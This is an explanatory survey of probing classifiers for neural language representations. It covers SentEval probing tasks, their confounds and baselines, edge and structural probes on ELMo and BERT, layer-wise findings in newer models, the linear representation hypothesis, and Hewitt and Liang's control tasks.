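The explanation is that English sentences are redundant. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense among all the verbs. Word vectors contain information about tense, and their average reflects whichever tense is more common in the sentence. The ban on shared target words does not prevent this, because the other verbs can still recur. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words scored 77.7 per cent, and its strongest cues for the past tense were verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced".

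A rule that always picked the majority tense would therefore score about 95 per cent, more than any of the encoders, so high accuracy on this task is not good evidence that a vector represents the main verb's tense in particular. The other 4.8 per cent of the test set, roughly 480 sentences, would be a better test.

Redundancy explains less of the results on number. Always guessing the majority number would give the subject's number correctly in only 75.9 per cent of test sentences, yet averaged vectors score 82.1, so they must contain some further cue. The translation encoder beats the majority rule by more, scoring 90.3.

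Averaged vectors also do surprisingly well on top constituents, scoring 68.1 per cent against 53.0 for the better word-counting baseline. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the average gives a rough picture of the parts of speech in a sentence. Questions like "How long before you leave us again?" belong to a class that always has a wh-word and often an auxiliary verb, and a probe can use these cues without information about structure.

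### The untrained encoder and the odd word out

On the odd-word-out task, the untrained BiLSTM-max scores 73.3 per cent. Training it on auto-encoding, translation, parsing or next-sentence prediction gives scores between 73.2 and 73.6, while training on inference lowers the score to 62.1. Because the untrained network does as well as the one trained on translation, the gap between the latter's 73.2 and the 54.2 for averaged vectors can't be attributed to knowledge of meaning acquired by learning to translate. It would have looked that way if the study had included only trained encoders and averaged vectors.

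Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture must be well suited to representing sentences, but they could not explain how. Multiplying word vectors by random recurrent weights leaves a trace of each word's position, but that should not help here, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. The network's errors also looked unlike human ones. In a sample where 48 per cent of the sentences were intact, people judged 62 per cent intact, while the probe on the untrained network judged 83 per cent modified. The probe's mistakes had no visible reason, whereas people's were understandable, since some replacements make perfectly good sentences, such as "I didn't come here to reunite you", where the original verb was "undermine".

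Later results make the 73.3 look doubtful. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reports 49.7 per cent for a random BiLSTM and 53.0 for one trained on inference, though its networks had different word vectors and dimensions, so this was not an exact replication. Perone and colleagues tested eleven kinds of sentence vector, and the best scored 59.2. Jawahar and colleagues got at most 65.2 from any layer of BERT, which is unlikely to be worse than a random network with 4 million parameters at spotting words that don't fit. The same layer of an untrained copy of BERT gave only chance accuracy.

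One possible cause is a fault in how some BiLSTM-max software took the maximum. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros to equal length. If the maximum includes the padding, a zero replaces any coordinate that was negative at every word, so a sentence's vector depends partly on the other sentences in its batch. Wieting and Kiela found that this inflated the downstream scores of an earlier BiLSTM-max encoder. In one set of film reviews, 91 per cent of the vectors altered by the padding belonged to the same class, which gave the classifier a cue unrelated to the text. Wieting and Kiela did not examine whether the fault affected the odd-word-out task. Such an effect would fit the scores on that task, since both encoders that take a maximum reach about 73 per cent in most versions, while BiLSTM-last stays between 49.6 and 55.6 per cent in all of them.

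A naive Bayes baseline that counted word pairs scored 39.9 per cent on this task, which Conneau and colleagues took as confirmation that superficial word-pair cues do not reveal the replacement. A second baseline, which counted single words, scored 38.0. But on a task with two equal classes, reversing every answer would turn 38.0 into 62.0 per cent, so the words did carry a cue. The cue may come from the rule that no replacement recurs across the data sets. A word that often marked modified sentences in training could then appear in the test set only as an ordinary word, and a classifier that had learned the association would be wrong more often than right.

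### The parser's mistakes

The encoder trained to write out parse trees beats the upper bound on four tasks, with 95.1 per cent on subject number against a bound of 88.0. The labels came from the Stanford Parser, and the encoder had learned to imitate the same parser, including its errors, so the result does not mean that it identifies subjects better than a linguist.

If 12 per cent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always gives the linguistically correct answer scores 88.0. A classifier that scores 95.1 must therefore reproduce the parser's errors on at least 7.1 per cent of all sentences, which is more than half of the errors. The 88.0 figure is uncertain, because a sample of 200 sentences has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, but 95.1 lies outside that margin.

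Other encoders also exceed some of the bounds by smaller amounts. The translation encoder, which was not trained on parse trees, scores 90.3 on subject number, and averaged word vectors beat the bound on tense by 4.1 points. Sampling error could explain both results. The probe may also contribute, since it trains on 100,000 labels from the parser and can learn the parser's consistent mistakes. A probe's accuracy measures agreement with the labels, which a program generated for half of these tasks.

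### Translation, inference and word content

Translation training gave better probing results than inference training on nearly every task. With BiLSTM-max, the French translation encoder led by 9.6 points on subject number and 11.4 on top constituents. But inference training did better on most downstream tasks. For example, it scored 86.7 per cent on customer reviews, against 81.1 for translation, and 84.5 on the SICK entailment test, against 79.3.

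After training on natural language inference, BiLSTM-max scores lower than its untrained version on all ten probing tasks. On the eleven downstream measures that Conneau and colleagues reported for it, the trained version scores higher on ten and ties on the other. Ranking the two by probing accuracy would therefore favour the less useful encoder. Conneau and colleagues warned against this in their conference slides, which state that sentence vectors "need not be good on probing tasks". They intended the tasks for finding out what encoders represent and did not want developers to build models that maximise the scores.

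Word content is the only task where the probe is clearly more accurate after inference training than after translation training, at 87.3 per cent against 58.3. The probe scored 88.8 per cent on the untrained network, so inference training mostly preserved the information supplied by the word vectors, while translation training made it harder for the probe to recover.

Auto-encoding has an even larger effect of this kind. The BiLSTM-max auto-encoder scores 99.1 per cent on sentence length but only 17.5 on word content, although it was trained to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the vector stores the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily extract. The change of subject matter from parliamentary speeches in training to books in the probing sentences may also lower the score, but it can't be the whole reason, because the translation encoders were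 trained on the same speeches and did much better. A low score like this one is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the information.

The architecture also affects what information probes can recover, even when two encoders perform about equally well on the same training task. The two BiLSTMs translated into French with similar success, scoring 27.3 and 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On bigram shift, however, probes were 62.3 per cent accurate with BiLSTM-last and 73.7 per cent accurate with BiLSTM-max.

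Conneau and colleagues also ran the probes after each round of training. In the translation encoders, accuracy on most tasks levelled off early, while translation quality kept improving. Accuracy kept rising on the word content task and fell on the sentence length task. The accuracy curves for French and Finnish were very similar, even though the French translations were consistently better.

### Which probing tasks go with downstream success

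Conneau and colleagues computed rank correlations between probing tasks and downstream tasks across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors. These correlations measure how similarly the encoders rank on two tasks. Word content correlated positively and significantly with every downstream task, and sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. After word content, odd word out and coordination inversion correlated positively with the most downstream tasks.

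Conneau et al. took the word-content result as a sign that the downstream tasks require little abstract knowledge, and that knowing which words a sentence contains is enough to do fairly well on them. In the slides, they asked whether these were the right downstream tasks. They guessed that an encoder that drops sentence length, which is superficial information, has more capacity for useful features.

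However, a correlation across encoders does not show that a downstream classifier uses the information. Many of the encoders shared an architecture or a training task, and anything else that varied with those could produce the same pattern. When Perone and colleagues tested newer encoders a month later, neither relationship held up well. The vectors that scored best on word content, at 98.9 per cent, combined several kinds of average, but they did not lead on the downstream classification tasks. Averaged vectors from ELMo, an LSTM language model, scored best on sentence length and on five of nine downstream classification tasks.

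### What a successful classifier was supposed to show

Tense can be read from the translation encoder's sentence vectors, but the fixed word vectors supplied nearly all of that information, since the untrained BiLSTM-max scores within half a point of the translation encoder. Conneau and colleagues' claim that a successful tense probe shows the encoder storing readable tense information is therefore too strong for their data. The evidence for learning is stronger on top constituents, where translation training adds 10.1 points to the untrained score, and on object number, where it adds 7.2.

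Conneau et al. also concluded that trained encoders "detect semantic acceptability" without having seen anomalous sentences. The coordination inversion task gives some support for this, because translation training raises accuracy from 68.3 to 75.4, but the odd-word-out task does not, because training did not improve its scores. None of the experiments altered a sentence vector, so they do not show whether a translation system uses the properties that the probes found.

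### Why others adopted the tasks

Conneau and colleagues released the data and code as part of SentEval, a toolkit that already included the downstream tasks. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019) credits the toolkit with encouraging work on evaluation, because researchers could plug in any sentence representation. This was easier because the probing tasks take only a single vector as input and do not depend on how an encoder works inside. Perone and colleagues applied them to ELMo within weeks, and Jawahar and colleagues applied all ten to every layer of BERT. Researchers could also compare new results with the published scores, which is how the odd-word-out result came into question.

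Researchers using the same data still had to choose how to set up the probe. Conneau and colleagues repeated their experiments with logistic regression instead of the hidden-layer probe and found similar results. For the French BiLSTM-max encoder, the hidden layer added more than three points only on tree depth, odd word out and coordination inversion. Belinkov counts this among a few studies in which a more complex probe scored higher but the trends stayed the same, and calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal.

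Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether the amount of training data affects how encoders compare, using seven encoders, four types of classifier and training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. For each classifier, they measured how well the encoders' scores at one training size correlated with those at another. The average correlation was above 0.8 for three of the classifiers and about 0.6 for naive Bayes. For the least similar pair of sizes, the correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.6. The amount of training data can therefore change which encoder looks best, even though the sentence vectors are the same.

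Because a program generates the labels, Conneau and colleagues expected the tasks to be easy to extend to other languages. Extending them proved harder for languages without good parsers, such as Georgian, and some tasks suit English better than languages with freer word order. A 2019 study of Polish by Katarzyna Krasnowska-Kieraś and Alina Wróblewska dropped bigram shift because of word order, and found that results for Polish and English mostly agreed. Eger and colleagues adapted several of the tasks to Turkish, Russian and Georgian and found that the English results did not carry over.

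## From sentence vectors to ELMo, BERT and large language models

The encoders that Conneau and colleagues tested compressed each sentence into one vector. From 2018 on, researchers increasingly worked with models that keep a separate vector for every token at every layer. The best known were ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, and BERT, a transformer. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the larger version of BERT computes 20 vectors at its input and 20 more after each of its 24 layers, for a total of 500.

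This changed what a probe could test. A sentence vector pools all the words, so a probe may rely on evidence from anywhere in the sentence. For example, a probe could recover the main verb's tense from averaged word vectors because the other verbs usually share it. A probe that reads only the main verb's vector can't use evidence from other words unless the model has moved it there. Researchers could also compare layers to see at what depth a property becomes easy to decode. The static vectors at each model's input provided a baseline.

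### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (*What do you learn from context?*, 2019) designed a single probe for many kinds of linguistic annotation. They treated each annotation as a labelled edge between two spans of text. In "Mary pushed John", one edge links "pushed" to "Mary" and labels her as the one pushing. Some tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, need only one span.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the given spans. It takes a learned weighted average of the vectors in each span, concatenates the two averages, and passes the result through a small multi-layer network that outputs a probability for each label. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe has to predict from the vectors at "Disney" and "it" whether the two words refer to the same thing. If it does this better than a probe on the static vectors of the same words, the model's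 vectors must contain information from the rest of the sentence.

Tenney and colleagues probed ELMo, BERT, the first GPT and CoVe, an LSTM trained to translate English into German. The table shows F1 scores for ELMo and the larger BERT. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicted. "Static" means a probe on the model's input vectors, and "full" means a probe on a learned mixture of all its layers. Proto-roles and coreference each have two data sets.

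| Task | What the probe predicts | ELMo static | ELMo full | BERT static | BERT full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | A word's class, such as noun | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | A word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
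| Semantic roles | A participant's part in an event | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Proto-roles 1 | Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles 2 | The same, on other text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Coreference | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Winograd coreference | The same, for pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
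| Relations | A real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

These scores are not comparable with those of a parser, because a parser also has to find the spans.

### What context adds

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps more with syntax than with semantics. In ELMo, context adds about 15 points on constituents and 14 on dependencies, but less than 5 on the first proto-role set, 1 on the second and nothing on the Winograd sentences. The same contrast appears within semantic role labeling, where context adds 19 points on core roles (such as who did something to whom), which grammar largely determines, and about 9 on roles such as purpose or cause.

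Relations are an exception, with a gain of 22 points on a task meant to require semantic reasoning. However, many of the examples contain a giveaway word such as "caused". When Tenney and colleagues gave the static baseline a list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70 per cent of the gap to ELMo. Such words are annotation artefacts, cues in the data that let a probe succeed without the ability the task was meant to test.

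The contrast between syntax and semantics is weaker for BERT. In the larger BERT, context adds 15.7 points on ordinary coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it adds on dependencies, but the proto-role gains remain small. BERT scores 61.4 on the Winograd sentences, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so this is only weak evidence of progress.

Two further baselines show where ELMo's gains come from. One was a copy of ELMo with its trained input layer but random weights above it, which beat the static vectors. The learned weights accounted for over 70 per cent of ELMo's improvement over those vectors. The other baseline let the probe combine each word's static vector with those of its neighbours. Using one neighbour on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the static vectors and ELMo, and using two closed 79 per cent. On constituents, the probe with two neighbours on each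 side matched ELMo, so most of what ELMo adds on that task comes from nearby words.

ELMo also carries information over longer distances. Its dependency score fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words with eight others between them, while the neighbour-based probes got worse quickly. The gap between ELMo and these probes was also larger on coreference, proto-roles and the less grammatical semantic roles. The gains on these tasks are small, but they depend more on distant words.

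### Comparing layers for transfer

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer for each of 17 English tasks. On the tasks with published results for comparison, the best layer of the larger BERT averaged 85.1, against 59.9 for static GloVe vectors. The best earlier systems without pretraining, most of them built for a single task, averaged 83.4. The linear probe beat those systems at detecting grammatical errors and classifying the meanings of prepositions but fell 7 points short at finding names.

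Liu and colleagues tried more powerful probes on ELMo to find out whether low scores meant that the vectors lacked the information. In error detection, adding a hidden layer raised the score from 29.4 to 47.5, and a small LSTM that could also take in the vectors of other words reached 48.9. The vectors evidently contained the information, but in a non-linear form. In another task, which was to identify the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the hidden layer raised the score from 67.5 to 78.8 and the LSTM reached 85.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that a single word's vector did not contain all the information needed for this task.

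In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first LSTM layer did best on most tasks. The transformers had no single best layer, but the best one for a given task was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues suspected that upper layers become less general because they specialise in the pretraining task. They tested this on the ELMo models by training a new output classifier on each layer to predict the neighbouring words. In the LSTMs, higher layers predicted words better but did worse on the probing tasks. The transformer version also predicted words best from its top layer, but its middle layers showed no steady trend.

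Their study also helps explain the random-weight results. In a completely untrained ELMo, the average probing score was 52.1 at the static layer and only 39.3 after the first LSTM layer. The random network in the edge-probing study had improved on its baseline, but that probe still had access to the static layer. When Liu and colleagues let their probe mix the untrained layers, it scored 54.4, slightly above the static layer alone. So random layers add some usable context, but they make the words harder for a linear probe to identify.

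### The pipeline claim

Language software traditionally worked in stages, each using the output of the ones before it. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled semantic roles and resolved pronouns. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied edge probing to BERT, with two measures of depth, to see whether its layers follow a similar order.

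For the first, the probe reads a weighted sum of all layers. The vector for token i is

h_i = γ × Σ s(ℓ) × h_i(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 0, 1, …, L

Here layer 0 is the static input, γ is a learned scale factor, and the weights s(ℓ) are positive numbers that add up to one. The probe learns separate weights for each task. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

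The second measure uses a series of probes. Probe 0 reads only the static vectors, probe 1 can mix layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the last layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

Suppose a three-layer model has weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 3. The centre of gravity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. Suppose also that the series of probes scores 70, 85, 88 and 90. The improvements are 15, 3 and 2, so the expected layer is (15 + 6 + 6) / 20 = 1.35. The two measures can differ because a layer may be the most useful overall even if earlier layers are already enough for most of the correct answers.

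On both measures, parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order at similar relative depths. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was usually spread over the whole network.

This order holds on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a place. Once the probes identify "toronto" as the object of "smoked" (meaning defeated), the label changes to organisation, which is correct for a sports team. A strict pipeline could not revise an earlier decision. Tenney and colleagues chose such examples from ambiguous sentences, so the examples do not show how common these revisions are.

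### Does the order depend on the measure?

Niu, Lu and Penn questioned the claim in a 2022 paper, *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* One reason for doubt is that the answer depends partly on how one measures depth, as the original results already show. For many tasks, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7 of the larger BERT, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

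The abstract of the pipeline paper lists entities between parsing and semantic roles, as in a traditional pipeline. But their expected layer is low, because probes already label many names correctly after the first layer. The mixing weights for entities are also only weakly concentrated in high layers.

A centre of gravity can also be misleading on its own. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and exactly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, the same as if all the information were in layer 12. And because each transformer layer adds to the vectors from the layer before, a high weight on layer 15 does not show that the information first appeared there.

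The expected layer avoids this last problem, but it depends on the test examples, and adding easy ones would lower it without any change to the model. The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. The edge-probing study found that nearby words are enough for most syntactic decisions, while coreference depends more on distant ones. Part of the order may therefore reflect distance rather than a progression from syntax to semantics. Liu and colleagues also thought it likely that some semantic features appear in higher layers only because they happen to help with the pretraining task.

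The agreement between the two measures on the five core tasks is still evidence that these tasks follow an order across BERT's layers on average, but not that later layers use the results of earlier ones, as in a pipeline.

### The structural probe

Edge probes label one span or pair of spans at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested for the whole parse tree instead. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to one other word, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Although "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence, it is four links away in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

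The probe is a matrix B, the same for all sentences. Training adjusts B so that the squared length of B(h_i − h_j) comes close to the tree distance d(i, j). For a sentence of n words, it minimises

(1/n²) × Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |, summed over all pairs of words

Take "Dogs chase cats", where both nouns depend on the verb. The tree distances are 1 between "dogs" and "chase", 1 between "chase" and "cats", and 2 between "dogs" and "cats". Suppose a model gives these vectors:

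- dogs: (1, 0, 7)
- chase: (0, 0, 2)
- cats: (0, 1, 6)

The squared distances between them are 26 for "dogs" and "chase", 17 for "chase" and "cats", and 3 for "dogs" and "cats", which don't match the distances in the tree. If B keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third, the transformed vectors are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. To draw a tree from such distances, the researcher connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. Here, this links each noun to the verb, while the original vectors would have linked "dogs" to "cats".

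Squaring matters because it makes an exact fit possible for any tree. Suppose each link is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and each word sits at the sum of the links that lead to it from the root. The difference between two words' positions is then made up of the links on the path between them, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared length is the number of those links. With ordinary distances, even a verb with three dependents has no exact layout, because each pair of dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb. Hewitt reports in his post that the squared version also worked considerably better in practice. Fitting a real model is harder because the same B has to work for every sentence.

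The distances do not show which word in a pair depends on the other. To find this direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of Bh_i approximates word i's depth, its number of links from the root. In the example, the first matrix also happens to give the depths, 0 for the verb and 1 for each noun.

The usual score for the distance probe is the percentage of links it recovers, regardless of direction. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, Hewitt and Manning's probe scored 79.8 per cent for layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT and 82.5 per cent for layer 15 of the 24-layer version on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed news text. Both layers lie a little past the middle, in line with Liu and colleagues' results for transformers. Hewitt and Manning report in their abstract that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT but not for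 the baselines, which included ELMo's static layer.

They took this as evidence that the models' vector spaces implicitly contain entire syntax trees, but the score supports only the weaker claim that the trees are there approximately. A 20-word sentence has 19 links. If each were correct with probability 0.825, independently of the others, the whole tree would be correct only about 3 per cent of the time. Errors in real sentences are probably not independent, so the true figure may be higher. Hewitt's post also shows trees that have obvious mistakes, such as "the" attached to a verb, but still place the subject close to its verb when several other nouns come between them.

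### Words and their forms in newer models

Models have since become much larger, and most of the well-known ones predict the next token instead of filling gaps as BERT does. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested whether older findings carry over to these newer models. They probed 25 models in up to six languages, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, open models from 2024. At each layer, one probe predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and another predicted its inflection (past tense for "walked").

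Linear probes identified the lemma with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in the first layers, but their accuracy fell in later layers. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from about 95 to 25 per cent, while accuracy in Russian fell only to between 60 and 80 per cent. Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy, so later layers still contain part of this information in a form that a linear probe misses. For inflection, linear probes were 90 to 100 per cent accurate at all layers in most languages and slightly less accurate in Turkish, and adding a hidden layer to the probe made almost no difference. Models further trained to follow instructions showed the same patterns.

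The two accuracy levels are not directly comparable because there are thousands of lemmas but few inflection categories. The difference in trend across layers is more informative because each task has the same classes at every layer. The form of a word often reveals its inflection, which makes the high accuracy on inflection in the earliest layers less surprising. The result shows that the information remains easy to read, but it does not show that the model works out inflection from context.

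Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less regular pattern across layers when they probed for the exact token. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models built to produce vectors for search and comparison. Linear probes identified the token easily in the first layers and least well around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The two studies used different models, labels and probes, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that word identity does not simply fade with depth.

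In the middle layers, where information about word identity declined, performance also dipped on several kinds of benchmark for sentence meaning. It usually peaked in the last few layers. Rizwan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that representations progress smoothly from words to meaning with depth.

They also tested how strongly wording affects the similarity between sentence vectors. Each test item has a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses most of the sentence's words but changes its meaning. For "the red cup is left of the blue plate", a distractor could swap the two colours. A representation succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Representations failed at all depths, most often around the middle, where token identity was hardest to decode. So wording can still shape a representation when a linear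 probe has trouble identifying the words. The models trained specifically to compare meanings almost always succeeded when the distractor changed a name, but often failed when it changed a colour, a size or a relation between objects.

These studies support one of the earlier findings, that word identity is easiest to read from layers near the input. Neither probed for parse trees, semantic roles or coreference, so they don't show whether the order of the BERT pipeline holds in newer models.

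Researchers still probe BERT, and the choice of baseline still matters. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled the words in five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to character, time, space, causality or none of these. A linear probe reached 94 per cent accuracy on BERT's vectors and 47 per cent on random vectors. But always answering "none" would score about 70 per cent. Random vectors also carry no information about which word is present, and 17 of the 25 causality labels belong to the words "for" and "therefore". Static word vectors, the baseline from edge probing, would have been a stricter comparison.

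### From linear probes to the linear representation hypothesis

Hewitt and Manning made their probe linear to keep it from learning to parse by itself, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The repeated success of linear methods then suggested that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in static word vectors, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single direction stood for gender. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated more generally that neural networks represent features of the input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" for this idea in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The idea appeals to researchers partly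 because, if a concept is a direction, they can measure it with a linear probe and try to change the model's behaviour by adding that direction to the activations.

Lee and colleagues report evidence for linear representations of many features, including sentiment, grammatical number and the latitude and longitude of places. But the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features this way, has counterexamples. Some models represent numbers on a spiral, and others represent the days of the week in a circle. A single direction cannot capture the circle because Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends of a line.

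The circle also shows why a linear probe's success does not establish the strong version. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and the probe scores each day by the dot product of the representation with that day's position. The correct day always gets the highest score, so the probe is perfect even though the days do not lie along one line.

The weak version holds that networks represent some features linearly. Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because defenders can always say that a feature found not to be linear was not one of the "some". They argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The choice of feature alone can reverse a result. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my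 piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. In another study, a linear map worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

Researchers have proposed competing explanations for why linear structure appears. Yibo Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that next-token training favours it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute it instead to the architecture, in which the output step and part of each attention step read the vectors linearly. If such a step reads a feature from a vector h as the dot product w · h, changing h at right angles to w does not change the result, so the relevant information lies along the same direction in every context.

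This argument assumes that a linear step reads the feature, so it does not cover features that only the non-linear perceptrons inside the layers use. In an experiment by Saurez and colleagues, a small transformer with a non-linear output network learned modular division with about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded. Linear structure can therefore arise without a linear output step, but the model can also solve the task without that structure.

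Lee and colleagues add that researchers writing about the hypothesis often confuse the claim that a feature is linearly decodable with the claim that the model uses it. They also note that the main mathematical results apply to a model's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this difference.

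## What a probe's accuracy measures

A linear probe on ELMo's vectors can assign the right part of speech to 97 per cent of the words in a test set. This might mean only that the vectors contain the information in some form. It might also mean that a simple classifier can easily extract the information after training on a few examples. Or the vectors may do little more than identify each word, and the probe learned how to tag words from its own labelled data. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to separate these explanations, and one group argued that the explanations differed less than they seemed to.

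### Untrained encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on four tasks: language modelling, translation, auto-encoding and skip-thought. They trained the networks on the same kind of text. Their baseline was an LSTM with random weights, as in the benchmark of Conneau and colleagues. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted a word's part of speech from the vector at that word alone.

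Zhang and Bowman also trained the probe on different amounts of labelled data, from about 40,000 sentences down to about 400. The table shows accuracies in per cent for the best LSTM layer. The simplest baseline gives each word the tag it has most often in the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
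| 10 per cent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1 per cent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The untrained network was only 3 points behind the language model with all the data, but with 1 per cent of it, the network was 20 points behind and did worse than the simple baseline. The gap also grew, from 8 points to 22, on a harder task with 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the states of an untrained LSTM still reveal which words are nearby, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Since the language model's vectors revealed less about neighbouring words but still allowed more accurate tagging than the untrained network's, this is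 good evidence that memorised word combinations do not explain the language model's tagging accuracy.

The number of labelled sentences used to train the probe can even reverse a ranking, and so change whether a network appears to learn anything about parts of speech from auto-encoding. An auto-encoder trained on 15 million sentences scored 93.1 with all the probe data, slightly less than the untrained network. With 1 per cent of the data, it scored 82.3, about 8 points more than the untrained network.

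The untrained network is also a check on comparisons between layers. Probes usually identify parts of speech more accurately from the first LSTM layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in the untrained network, so it may come from the architecture rather than from training.

### Control tasks

Probing an untrained encoder tests the same labels on different representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead keeps ELMo's representations and replaces the labels with random ones.

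They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same probabilities as the tags have in real text. Every occurrence of the word received that tag, whatever the context, so "dog" might always count as an adverb and "quickly" as a plural noun. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these labels. The probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess for words that did not occur in its training data.

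They built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For a linear probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer, the selectivity on parts of speech is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. For a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one. The larger probe can memorise arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2.

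| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

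"Rank 10" means the probe first compresses the vector to ten numbers. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a single learned matrix, then by the other word's vector.

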